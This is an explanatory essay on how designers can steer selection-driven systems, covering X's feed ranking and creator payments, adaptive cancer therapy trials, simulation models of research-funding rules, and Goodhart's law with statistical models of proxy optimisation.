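# Steering selection-driven systems by redesigning their objectives, filters and incentives

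## What selection is and what a designer can change

Selection is a process in which some variants in a population persist or spread more than others, whether or not anyone intends the result. The idea comes from biology, where the variants are organisms and their genes, but the same pattern appears among firms in a market, posts on a social media feed, research methods, lines of cancer cells and the behaviours that an AI system picks up in training. These processes often produce results that no participant chose. For example, if readers of a feed tap on whatever catches their eye and authors write more of what was well received last time, after a year the feed may have a tone that few of them would have asked for.

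People set many of the rules that govern selection. A platform's engineers write the formula that ranks posts, a funding agency decides which applications qualify, and a developer decides which answers earn an AI system a high score in training. A designer here is anyone who can change the rules of a selection process. Steering means changing the direction in which selection moves a population, not only its speed.

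People disagree about how much a designer can change. Optimists point to markets that economists have redesigned. Sceptics expect a designer who gives up the old rule's benefits to lose out to competitors, or expect participants to adapt until the new rule produces much the same result. Others think these rules matter less than the structure behind them, such as who owns a platform and how it makes money.

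### Three conditions and no intention

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal survival), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how well they survive and reproduce, so an advantage carries over to the next generation (transmission). While all three hold, the population will change. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

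These conditions do not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin says that cultural inheritance would serve as well as genes. They do not require a struggle over scarce resources either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. The variants do not have to be alive either. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues used an enzyme to copy strands of RNA in a test tube. Copying errors produced a mutant that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. The mutant was therefore fitter only when the experimenters added the inhibitor.

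Posts on a feed vary, some reach far more readers than others, and people transmit what succeeds by repeating what did well and imitating others who did well. If nobody learned from a post's success, a ranking formula could reorder each day's posts but could not change what people wrote the next day. Engagement ranking orders posts by the clicks, replies, shares or viewing time that a model predicts for them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post do learn, and that engagement ranking is therefore a "selection environment" that gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. The piece is a commentary and offers more argument than measurement.

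The clearest case for selection without intention comes from economics. Textbooks of the mid-twentieth century assumed that firms maximise profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) replied that this gives a manager no guidance under uncertainty. Each action has a spread of possible outcomes, and "choose the maximum" does not settle whether to prefer a higher average with more risk or a lower one with less. Economists' predictions about firms can still hold without the assumption, because the market selects among firms after they act. Firms that make a profit survive, whether the profit came from foresight, imitation or luck, and firms that make losses disappear. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as somebody still wins a race in which every runner loafs.

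Alchian illustrates selection with travellers who use no intelligence. Thousands of them leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the petrol is then moved to another road, the pattern of travel changes, even though no traveller has changed course.

The same reasoning can be used to predict the effects of policy. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says that they have not adjusted their workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals. More of them survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour, a change that a survey of managers would not detect.

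Alchian thought that real firms copy visible success rather than act at random. They often copy badly, and some of the bad copies turn out better than the original. Imitation, innovation and profit correspond to heredity, mutation and natural selection in biology. But selection can work only on what somebody has tried, so the survivors may be far from the best possible. They may also have survived by luck. Alchian illustrates this with a game borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops once the winner of the first toss and the loser are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a century may also owe its age to luck, so a designer who treats every survivor as evidence of what the rule favours will sometimes be wrong.

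### Three levers on one feed

The objective of a selection process is the quantity it uses to score variants. A filter is a rule that determines which variants may compete or survive. An incentive is a link between what participants do and what they gain or lose. A designer can change any of the three. The "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter) has all of them.

X (2026) describes the scoring in notes that accompany the feed's code. For each post and each reader, a model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. Each probability is multiplied by a weight, and the results are added to give the post's score. The weights are positive for actions such as likes and reposts and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. A designer changes the objective by changing the weights or the list of actions. The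 notes don't give the weights' values, but older figures show how much they matter. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis by a New York University research centre, a reply was worth 27 retweets in files that Twitter released in 2023, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. Taken at face value, those weights put a post with a 1% chance of drawing a reply above a post with a 20% chance of a retweet, other things being equal. Platforms tend to adjust their weights frequently, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

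A designer can set an objective without knowing what it will favour. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and relies on a model that learns from each reader's past engagement to determine relevance. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that the feed can therefore tilt towards angry and populist material without anybody writing that into the code, because the model learns from reactions and anger draws reactions. This is an expert's inference from the design, but the mechanism is the one Alchian described, with engagement in place of profit.

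Before scoring posts for a reader's feed, X filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen, posts containing words the reader has muted, and posts by authors the reader has blocked. After scoring, it filters out deleted posts, spam and violent material. Unlike a heavy penalty, a filter removes a post however popular it is. For example, if X predicts that a reader would block an author, it lowers the post's score, but the post can still appear if it is strong enough on other counts. If the reader has actually blocked the author, X removes all of that author's posts from the reader's feed.

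The incentive is separate from the ranking code. X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, which began to replace an older revenue-sharing scheme in September 2026, pays eligible authors every two weeks according to how many paying subscribers see their original posts in the home feed. Copied, lightly edited or compiled material earns nothing. X's Allegra Jacchia said the older scheme "had reached a point where its incentives were misaligned" (Ammon News, *X replaces ‘misaligned’ revenue sharing program with Original Content Rewards*, 2026); creators were working to maximise payouts, while X wanted new material from them. Incentives can also be non-monetary. *From Likes to Trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) treats likes as a reward from which users learn what to share, and proposes adding a reward for accuracy.

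Alchian traced the prevalence of any behaviour to the probability that somebody tries it and the probability that it survives once tried. Objectives and filters affect survival, while incentives mostly affect what people try. These levers also interact. X pays authors by the number of views, and its ranking formula strongly influences who gets views, so the payments reward much of what the formula favours, except for material the programme excludes. If a designer changed only the payments, the unchanged formula could counteract or reinforce the change.

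### Direction, speed and duration

Suppose a feed has 100 posts, half careful and half outraged. Each careful post prompts two new posts of its own kind, each outraged post prompts three, and the new posts replace the old. After one round the feed has 100 careful posts and 150 outraged ones, so the careful share has fallen from 50% to 40%. The numbers are arbitrary, but there is some reason to give outrage the higher one. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports research that found a tilt toward outrage on X.

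In general, if careful posts have a share p and a payoff a, and outraged posts have a payoff b, the careful share after one round is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). The ratio of careful posts to outraged ones is easier to follow because it changes by a factor of a/b each round. Here the factor is 2/3, so the careful share drops below 10% in the sixth round and keeps falling. Lewontin makes the same point about pollen, noting that when a type's advantage does not depend on how common it is, no mixture is stable and one type disappears. In the evening primrose, pollen with one version of a gene has a 2.7 to 1 advantage over pollen with the other, enough to cut the weaker version to a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 generations.

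The designer can now add a bonus for careful posts. A bonus of 0.5 raises their payoff to 2.5, still below 3, and their share after one round is 45% instead of 40%. A bonus of 1.5 raises their payoff to 3.5, and their share rises to 54%.

| Bonus for careful posts | Careful share after 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40% | 31% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 41% | 29% | 14% |
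| 1.5 | 54% | 58% | 68% | 82% |

The smaller bonus delays the decline of careful posts without reversing it. After five rounds, 29% of posts are careful, compared with 12% without the bonus, so someone who compared the two feeds then might well report a large benefit. But the share of careful posts still falls below 10% in the thirteenth round, instead of the sixth. It rises only when the bonus exceeds 1, the gap between the two payoffs. Comparing two feeds on a single date therefore cannot show whether a bonus has reversed the decline or only delayed it, and the trend is needed to tell.

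A filter can have the same effect as a bonus. If the designer removes a third of the outraged posts before anyone sees them, the rest prompt an average of two new posts per original outraged post, including those removed, which matches the rate for careful posts. Removing half raises the share of careful posts to 57% after one round.

The direction of a change does not determine how long it lasts. Suppose the bonus of 1.5 runs for five rounds, raising the careful share to 68%, and then stops. The old payoffs of 2 and 3 apply again, and the share falls to 59% after one round and 49% after two, which erases the gains from all five bonus rounds.

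The effect of a temporary intervention can also last after it ends. If Spiegelman had taken the inhibitor out of the test tube, the two kinds of RNA would have grown at the same rate, and the mixture would have stayed where selection had left it. Where a variant's payoff rises as the variant becomes more common, a temporary intervention can even start a change that continues without it. Suppose careful posts earn 2 plus twice their share of the feed, perhaps because readers who see many of them come to expect them, while outraged posts still earn 3. The tipping point is then a 50% share. If careful posts start at 40%, their share falls, but a bonus of 1 for just two rounds raises it to 52%, and it keeps rising after the bonus ends. The lasting effect of a temporary intervention therefore depends on the payoffs that remain when it stops, and a designer who does not know those payoffs has to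 be ready to continue the intervention.

### The argument for steering

The argument that a designer can steer a selection process and keep it on its new course requires all five of its premises. Critics differ over which premise they reject.

1. What persists depends on the rule of selection. Alchian's travellers and the RNA experiments both support this, and the copying example makes it true by construction. Outside such examples it holds only so far as the rule outweighs luck, and only among variants that somebody actually produces.

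2. The designer can express the wanted outcome in something that the rule can score. The example took for granted that a platform can tell a careful post from an outraged one. In practice platforms score a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and by Goodhart's law a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target.

3. A workable rule exists that gets the outcome from self-interested participants at a bearable cost. Authors know better than the platform how well they checked a post, and some will say whatever pays. The cost is a difficulty of its own. When half the posts are careful, a bonus of 1.5 costs the designer 0.75 per post across the whole feed; when 82% are careful it costs about 1.24. The bill grows as the policy succeeds.

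4. Adaptation does not undo the effect. Adaptation is the change in behaviour, by participants or by algorithms, that follows a change of rules, and the example left it out. Suppose authors learn to dress up a third of the outraged posts well enough to collect the bonus of 1.5. Outraged posts then earn 3.5 on average, the same as careful ones, and the careful share stops rising. If the disguise works any more often than that, the share falls again.

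5. The designer can keep the rule in place. X at one point gave more weight to a creator's local audience when it calculated payouts, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns X, reversed the change after a backlash, according to Ammon News. Rivals can exert the same pressure as users. If all platforms would do better with calmer feeds but each gains readers by being the one that stays outraged, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a designer who moves alone may not be able to afford the better rule for long.

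## Changing which variants survive in cancer treatment and research funding

If what persists depends on the rule of selection, changing a filter should change the mix of variants that passes through it. Cancer treatment allows a fairly direct test. Tumour cells differ in how well they survive a given drug, so the drug acts as a filter, which a doctor can apply or withdraw. In research funding, the variants are laboratories' methods and the filter is the decision about who gets a grant. This case is harder to test, and most of the evidence comes from simulations.

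### How sensitive cells hold resistant ones down

Oncologists usually give a cancer drug at the highest dose the patient can tolerate and continue until the tumour grows again. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, argue that this can be a mistake when a cure is not possible. An advanced tumour often contains some resistant cells before treatment starts, but competition from sensitive cells for space and nutrients keeps them a small minority. A maximum dose kills the sensitive cells, and the resistant ones then multiply without competitors, a process biologists call competitive release.

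Resistance also tends to put a cell at a disadvantage when the drug is absent. A cell that survives by pumping the drug out, for example, spends energy on building and running the pumps, so without the drug it competes less well than its sensitive neighbours. Removing the drug therefore makes selection favour sensitive cells, whereas removing the inhibitor in Spiegelman's test tubes would only have halted selection.

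Adaptive therapy is a dosing method that exploits this reversal. The doctor treats until the tumour has shrunk by a set amount, stops while plenty of sensitive cells remain, and lets the tumour grow back. Most of the regrowth comes from sensitive cells, so the same drug works again in the next round. The patient has a sizeable tumour throughout, and the aim is to control it for as long as possible.

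Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, describe the competition with a pair of equations. In slightly simplified form, the one for resistant cells is:

growth of resistant cells = r × R × (1 − (R + αS) / 10,000)

Here R and S are the numbers of resistant and sensitive cells, r sets the pace of growth, and 10,000 is an arbitrary limit on the number of cells the tumour can support. The term α measures how strongly one sensitive cell holds back resistant growth, compared with one more resistant cell. Resistant cells decline whenever R + αS is above 10,000. If α is 6, the value Zhang and colleagues fitted to their patients, about 1,700 sensitive cells are enough to make a small resistant population shrink. If α is 2, it takes about 5,000.

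In the model, the drug lowers the number of sensitive cells that the tumour can support from 10,000 to 1,000. Even with an α of 6, 1,000 sensitive cells add only 6,000 to the sum, so a small resistant population grows. The doctor therefore has to stop the drug before there are too few sensitive cells to suppress the resistant ones.

### The Moffitt prostate trial

Zhang and colleagues tried this at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, in men whose prostate cancer had spread and was growing despite treatment that had cut off the body's main supply of testosterone. Some cells in such tumours make testosterone, and others depend on what neighbouring cells make. The drug abiraterone harms both kinds by blocking an enzyme needed to make testosterone. A third kind does not need testosterone and resists the drug. Doctors can roughly track the total number of cancer cells by measuring PSA, a protein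 that prostate cells release into the blood.

Each patient took abiraterone daily until his PSA had fallen by more than half. He then stopped, had his PSA checked every four to six weeks and a scan every twelve weeks, and started again when his PSA returned to its original level. The cycle repeated until the cancer progressed while he was on the drug. Because the timing depended on each man's tumour, cycles lasted from three months to more than a year.

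The 2017 report covered 11 men on adaptive therapy, who had taken 47% of the usual amount of drug. Their median time until scans showed the cancer progressing was at least 27 months, a lower bound because only one of them had progressed. The 16.5-month figure often cited alongside it comes from a separate trial of continuous abiraterone with 546 patients. Zhang and colleagues also looked at 16 Moffitt patients on continuous dosing, whose median was 14 months.

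By 2022 the adaptive group had grown to 17 patients. Zhang and colleagues report that the group's median time to progression was 33.5 months, against 14.3 months in the comparison group of 16, and its median survival was 58.5 months, against 31.3. Patients in the adaptive group took the drug at 54% of the usual rate. Four of them were still cycling on and off the drug without progression after 53 to 70 months, while everyone in the comparison group had died.

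These differences are large, but the comparison was not randomised. The researchers searched medical records for comparison patients who met the trial's entry requirements but had standard dosing. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, objected that the first report gave no information on blood measures that are known to predict how patients fare on abiraterone, such as lactate dehydrogenase and haemoglobin. The comparison with the 546 patients was also unfair, because the Moffitt trial only admitted men who had already responded to the drug, while the larger trial enrolled people who had not yet taken it. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous dosing until somebody ran a proper randomised trial.

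Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues agreed in *Response to Mistry* (2021) that both controls were imperfect. They published patient tables showing that the two Moffitt groups were similar in starting PSA, where the cancer had spread and how abnormal the tumour cells looked under a microscope. But Moffitt had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase in the comparison group, so that part of the objection stands. They did not run the randomised study they had planned, because doctors had begun to prescribe abiraterone at an earlier stage of the disease. Instead, they started a second adaptive trial at that stage.

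Another reason for caution is that the Moffitt comparison group included only men who had responded to abiraterone, yet their cancer progressed sooner than that of the 546 patients, who included non-responders. Perhaps these men were sicker than typical trial participants. Zhang and colleagues point out that a recent study of routine care found a median of 13.0 months, which makes the group's 14.3 months look more ordinary. With only 33 patients, who were self-selected, it is hard to say how much of the 19-month difference is due to the dosing. It is much easier to support the more modest conclusion that roughly halving the drug did not make the cancer progress faster.

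Pausing a drug is not enough by itself. In an earlier randomised trial of hormone treatment for prostate cancer, patients who took breaks did no better than patients treated continuously, after a median follow-up of 9.8 years. Those who took breaks had first been treated continuously for about eight months, and could pause only if their PSA had fallen to a very low level. When Zhang and colleagues simulated this schedule, hardly any sensitive cells were left by the first break. This explanation is plausible and fits the trial result, but it comes from the same family of models that inspired the Moffitt trial. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* (2025) adds that trials of this kind applied the same schedule to every patient.

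Zhang and colleagues explain their failures similarly. The protocol required a scan to confirm each response, but scans came only every three months, so some men stayed on the drug for weeks or months after their PSA had halved. In some cases, PSA fell below 10% of its starting level. In the simulations, restarting the drug late did little harm, but stopping it late let the resistant cells take over. Stopping after a 20% fall in PSA worked better than stopping after a 50% fall, and waiting for an 80% fall worked worse. This explanation is retrospective and relies on a model fitted to the same patients, so it needs to be tested in a new trial.

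### What later trials and reviews add

Two randomised trials should give a better answer. ANZadapt compares adaptive with standard dosing in 168 men with the same stage of prostate cancer as in the Moffitt trial, and ACTOv aims to enrol 80 women with ovarian cancer. Neither had results when Valcz, Gatenby and colleagues reviewed the field in *Adaptive cancer therapy* (2025). In *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (May 2026), Wu, Strobl and Scott still described the prostate findings as initial. They wrote that adaptive therapy is feasible and can reduce drug use while "maintaining, and potentially extending, tumor control".

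Wu and colleagues also list the conditions the method requires. Resistant cells must exist before treatment in numbers that a maximum dose cannot eliminate; otherwise it is better to try to kill all the cancer cells. Sensitive and resistant cells must compete, and ideally resistance puts cells at a disadvantage when the drug is absent. The drug must not make sensitive cells drug-tolerant, unless they quickly become sensitive again during breaks in treatment.

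Valcz and colleagues think the last condition may be the weak point, because cells can become resistant without genetic change. The surrounding tissue can shield them, they can shift into a slow-growing state that many drugs hardly affect, and they can receive drug pumps from other cells in small packets of membrane. In these cases the drug does more than select among existing variants. The sensitive cells that adaptive therapy preserves become a source of new resistant ones, so keeping more of them may not help. The warning is somewhat more credible because Robert Gatenby, who pioneered adaptive therapy, co-wrote the review.

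There is more direct evidence, at least in bowel cancer, that pauses in treatment can reduce the number of resistant cells. Wu and colleagues cite the CHRONOS trial, which used tumour DNA in the blood to identify patients whose resistant cells had disappeared during a break. Those patients could then benefit from the same type of drug again. Tumour DNA can show which kinds of cell make up a tumour, whereas PSA only indicates how many there are in total. Two melanoma trials are now using this DNA to guide adaptive dosing.

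Leaving a tumour in place can also lead to new mutations, new metastases and severe symptoms, as Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic*. They also point out a conflict with the usual criteria for judging treatment, which call for stopping a drug once the tumour has grown 20% from its smallest size. Adaptive therapy deliberately lets tumours regrow by far more than that. However, in a small study of the prostate protocol, the average yearly cost per patient fell from $146,782 to $79,093, mostly because patients used less drug.

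### Steering by the order of drugs

Adaptive therapy tries to keep a tumour's composition roughly the same. In evolutionary steering, which is more ambitious, the doctor uses one drug to change which cells dominate, choosing it so that the survivors are vulnerable to the next drug.

Suppose a tumour contains resistant cells of types y and z. Drug 1 spares both, drug 2 spares only z and drug 3 spares only y. Giving drug 1 and then drug 2 leaves a tumour of z cells that neither drug can treat, but giving drug 3 and then drug 2 kills all the tumour cells. Acar, Nichol and colleagues (2020) gave this example in *Exploiting evolutionary steering to induce collateral drug sensitivity in cancer*, then looked for something similar in real lung cancer cells.

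Researchers tagged a million cells with genetic barcodes, grew them to about 120 million and divided them among eight large flasks. Three flasks received the drug gefitinib, three received trametinib, and two served as controls. The doses were high enough to cut growth by 90%. Resistant cells filled the gefitinib flasks again after four weeks and the trametinib flasks after nine. Flasks given the same drug ended up with much the same barcodes in similar proportions, so the resistant lineages were already present at the start and the outcome was largely predictable.

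Cells resistant to both drugs made up about 0.9% of the original mixture, 22% after gefitinib and 86% after trametinib. These figures suggest that gefitinib would be much less likely to work after trametinib than trametinib would be after gefitinib. All the resistant populations also grew more slowly than the original cells once the drug was gone.

The trametinib survivors had become much more sensitive to a third drug, quisinostat, which is the kind of weakness that steering is meant to create. Some individual gefitinib survivors were highly sensitive to the drug capmatinib, one of them to a dose more than 255 times lower than the controls needed. But the gefitinib survivors as a whole were no more sensitive than before, because they included cells that had become resistant in another way. Acar and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is far from clinical use, because it used a single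 cell line, without an immune system or surrounding tissue, and doses that patients may not tolerate.

### How careless methods spread without cheating

Scientists have complained for decades that many published findings are false, and have urged each other to use better methods. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that these appeals fail because selection works against them. Laboratories use different methods. Methods that produce more publications help people win jobs, and those people teach the methods to their students. This again meets the three conditions for selection, even if nobody cheats or notices what is happening, but publication count is only a proxy for good research.

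Their model contains 100 simulated labs. Each has an effort level, from 1 to 100, for avoiding false positives, which are results that seem to confirm a false hypothesis. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Only one hypothesis in ten is true, and journals accept new findings only if they are positive. At each step an old lab closes, and a successful lab founds a new one with nearly the same methods.

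The model's formulas show how strong the pressure to reduce effort is. All labs start with an effort of 75, which gives them a false positive rate of 5% and about 8 papers per 100 time steps. A lab that makes the minimum effort has a false positive rate of 67% but publishes about 68 papers in the same time. Of its papers, 88% are wrong, compared with 36% of the careful lab's, which are wrong mainly because true hypotheses are so rare. If labs copy those that publish most, effort should collapse, and it did in the simulations.

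Smaldino and McElreath then tested whether replication could stop the decline under favorable conditions. They made replications easy to publish, and a failed replication took away 100 times the credit the original lab had gained from the paper. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still fell to its minimum. Some careless labs always escaped detection, and these had the longest publication lists.

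The real-world evidence is thinner. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a real effect. Across papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011, the average power to detect small effects was 24%, with no sign of improvement, although a well-known article had called for more powerful studies in 1962. Their theory predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if researchers knowingly cut corners to publish more. Smaldino and McElreath suspect that both explanations are true.

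In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023), a programmer rebuilt the model from its written description without looking at the original code. The main result held, and four of the five figures matched. The fifth differed because the original program had a bug that stopped labs from acting on their inclination to replicate. With the bug fixed, labs first turned almost entirely to replication, since quick and careless replications were a reliable way to publish. Once effort had fallen far enough, careless new findings became more rewarding and the labs switched back. The false positive rate still ended at 67%. Rebuilding the model confirmed what follows from its assumptions but did not test how well they describe real laboratories.

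### Four ways to hand out grants

A funding agency can change its own rules quickly, but it cannot easily change how universities hire. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) extended the model to test whether changing the funding rules would be enough.

Each of the 100 labs now begins with a false positive rate of 5% and enough money for ten studies. Labs with money test a hypothesis and try to publish the result. Then an old lab closes, and the lab with the most papers among ten chosen at random founds a new lab with a similar false positive rate. Finally, ten randomly chosen labs apply for a grant, and one gets it. The grant pays for between 10 and 85 studies, depending on the simulation. In this version careful work takes no longer than careless work, which makes reform easier.

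Smaldino and colleagues compared several funding rules:

- **Publication record.** The applicant with the most papers wins. Methods deteriorated rapidly, since grants and hiring now rewarded the same thing.
- **Pure lottery.** Chance decides. Methods deteriorated more slowly but ended up just as bad.
- **Rigour.** The applicant with the lowest false positive rate wins. Methods stayed good as long as grants were small.
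- **Lottery above a threshold.** Chance decides, but only among labs whose false positive rate is below a limit. This worked well even when the limit was as lenient as 20% or 30%. In many cases a limit of 30% cut the share of false findings in the literature by 60%, compared with a pure lottery.

A pure lottery removes the advantage that prolific labs have in winning money, but it fails because it doesn't change what happens after the money arrives. Out of 100 funded studies, a lab with a false positive rate of 5% gets about 12 publishable results and a lab with a rate of 50% gets 53, so others still copy the second lab. A threshold works because it cuts off money to labs like the second one, however many papers they have. Methods would benefit even if funders gave only a fifth of grants to the most rigorous labs and awarded the rest at random.

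In the model's other reforms, journals publish more negative results or their reviewers catch more errors. The table shows how each reform would affect the same two labs per 100 studies, based on the model's settings.

| Journal policy | Papers from the careful lab (5%) | Papers from the careless lab (50%) | Share of the careless lab's papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only positive results, no effective review | 12 | 53 | 85% |
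| Half of negative results also published | 56 | 76 | 60% |
| All negative results also published | 100 | 100 | 47% |
| Only positive results, review stops half of errors | 10 | 30 | 74% |
| Only positive results, review stops 90% of errors | 8 | 12 | 36% |

When reviewers stop 90% of errors, the careless lab's published papers are as reliable as the careful lab's were without review. But the careless lab still publishes about 50% more papers than the careful one, so its methods keep spreading. Similarly, in the simulations, good but imperfect peer review made the literature more reliable but left labs' methods as poor as before unless funders also rewarded rigour. Publishing negative results improved methods only when journals treated them almost the same as positive ones. When funders rewarded rigour, even small improvements at the journals helped.

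Smaldino and colleagues worry that journal policies could keep errors out of the literature without improving how labs do research, so false findings would quickly return if journals dropped those policies. A grant filter that improves research methods should have a longer-lasting effect, although nothing in the model suggests that funders could safely abandon it while hiring still rewards publication counts.

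Evidence from real institutions is much more limited. According to Smaldino and colleagues, few funders used lotteries in 2019, and their case for thresholds rests on the simulation. There is slightly more evidence for registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan before anyone collects data and promises to publish the results regardless. Smaldino and colleagues cite a study by Allen and Mehler, which found that negative results were far more common in registered reports than in the general literature. That is encouraging, since a lab gains nothing from a false positive if the journal has already accepted the paper, and reviewers can reject a weak design before it produces any results. But researchers choose the format themselves, so those who use it may already have been more careful. The comparison also covers only what gets published, so it cannot show whether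 a lab that has done one registered report works differently on its next ordinary study.

### What a filter needs in order to steer

The evidence for the first premise is stronger in cancer treatment than in research funding. In the lung cancer experiment, changing the drug clearly and repeatedly changed which cells survived. The prostate trial suggests that this can benefit patients, though the randomised results could change that conclusion. For research funding, an independent programmer has confirmed a coherent model, but there is little direct observation of methods changing after a funder changed its rules.

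In both cases, steering depends on a measurable trait. PSA is cheap to measure and fairly reliable. A lab's false positive rate is a known number in a computer simulation, but a real funder has to estimate it from research plans, open data and reputation. This takes time and gives applicants something to imitate. Smaldino and colleagues warn that labs could adopt the outward signs of open science without the care these are supposed to indicate. A lenient threshold helps because a funder only has to recognise the worst methods, not rank the best.

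The designer also has to control the filter that determines which variants survive. A doctor decides whether the patient takes the drug, but a funder controls only one of the two filters that act on a lab. Hiring committees control the other, and in the model they keep favouring whoever publishes most. The funder can still succeed because labs without money cannot publish, so funders have less influence in fields where research is cheap.

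Finally, a single change is rarely enough. Nourmohammad and Eksin (2021), in *Optimal evolutionary control for artificial selection on molecular phenotypes*, treat steering evolution as a feedback control problem, in which the designer measures the population, adjusts the selection pressure and measures again. They show mathematically that the best plan can include steps that look like mistakes at the time, such as stopping a drug that is still working. How closely the designer has to monitor the population depends on how fast and how predictably it changes.

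Both cases went wrong when adjustments came too rarely. The men in the Moffitt trial who waited months for a scan took the drug for too long and, if the simulations are right, lost the sensitive cells that were protecting them. In the funding model, a lab that got a very large grant early could publish for a long time without competing for funding again, so even a rule that funded only the most rigorous applicants could fail to stop methods from getting worse.

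## Choosing the objective and why optimising a measure can miss the goal

The second premise of the argument for steering is that a designer can express the desired outcome as something the rule can score. PSA came close in the prostate trial, but most objectives are further from what the designer wants.

### Two warnings from the 1970s

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in circulation to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the definition of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the measures the banks had picked had broken down the most. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that any regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He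 recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he meant this as a throwaway line and had only limited observations to support it. The better-known wording, about a measure that becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think arguably came first. Campbell's law is that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. For example, police departments under pressure to solve a higher share of crimes could corrupt the number by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. Some also distorted the justice system by giving burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries,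 possibly including ones they had not committed. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

In these cases people changed their behaviour because of the measure. A proxy can also fail when nobody reacts to it, because selecting the highest scores also selects the largest errors.

### When half of every gain is real

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this purely statistical failure. They write the proxy as

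M = G + e

where M is the measured score, G is the true value and e is the error. Suppose a platform wants informative posts and has a model that scores them. True value and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent of each other. If a post scores 4, its value and its error are equally good candidates for explaining the high score, so on average each accounts for 2. Half of any gain in the score is real.

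The table shows what happens as the platform becomes more selective.

| Posts kept | Average score | Average true value | Correlation of score and value among posts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

The correlation drops because the remaining posts have such similar scores that the scores do little to tell them apart. In that sense the measure is no longer a good one. But harder selection is still worthwhile, because the true value of the selected posts keeps rising. If the platform could have ranked posts by true value, the top 1% would have averaged 2.67, so ranking by the flawed score achieves about 70% of what a perfect score would.

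*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to goals and errors that are not independent. The real share of a gain in the score is (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. If a is 4 and b is 1, the share is 80% when the goal and error are independent. It falls to 71% if c is 1, because good posts then tend to be overrated, and rises to 100% if c is −1. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the true value keeps growing with the score.

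### Why rare, enormous errors matter

These results depend on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A post with a score of 10 could have a value of 5 and an error of 5, or a value of 0 and an error of 10. Under the bell curve, the first combination is about 72 billion times more likely, so an extreme score is good evidence of a very good post.

Now suppose that the error follows a power law, a distribution in which large values are uncommon but not extremely rare. If its density has exponent 3.5, an error of 10 is only about 11 times rarer than an error of 5. The goal still follows the bell curve, so a value of 5 remains very rare. An ordinary post with an error of 10 is then more than 20,000 times likelier than an even split of 5 and 5. The top-ranked posts are therefore mostly mistakes, such as a video that thousands of people left playing after they fell asleep.

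El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove how stricter selection affects the true value of the selected posts for several combinations of goal and error. When the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, which gives it a heavier tail than the bell curve, stricter selection raises the true value up to a point and then has no further effect. When the error follows a power law, the true value first rises and then falls, until the most selective rule does no better than picking posts at random.

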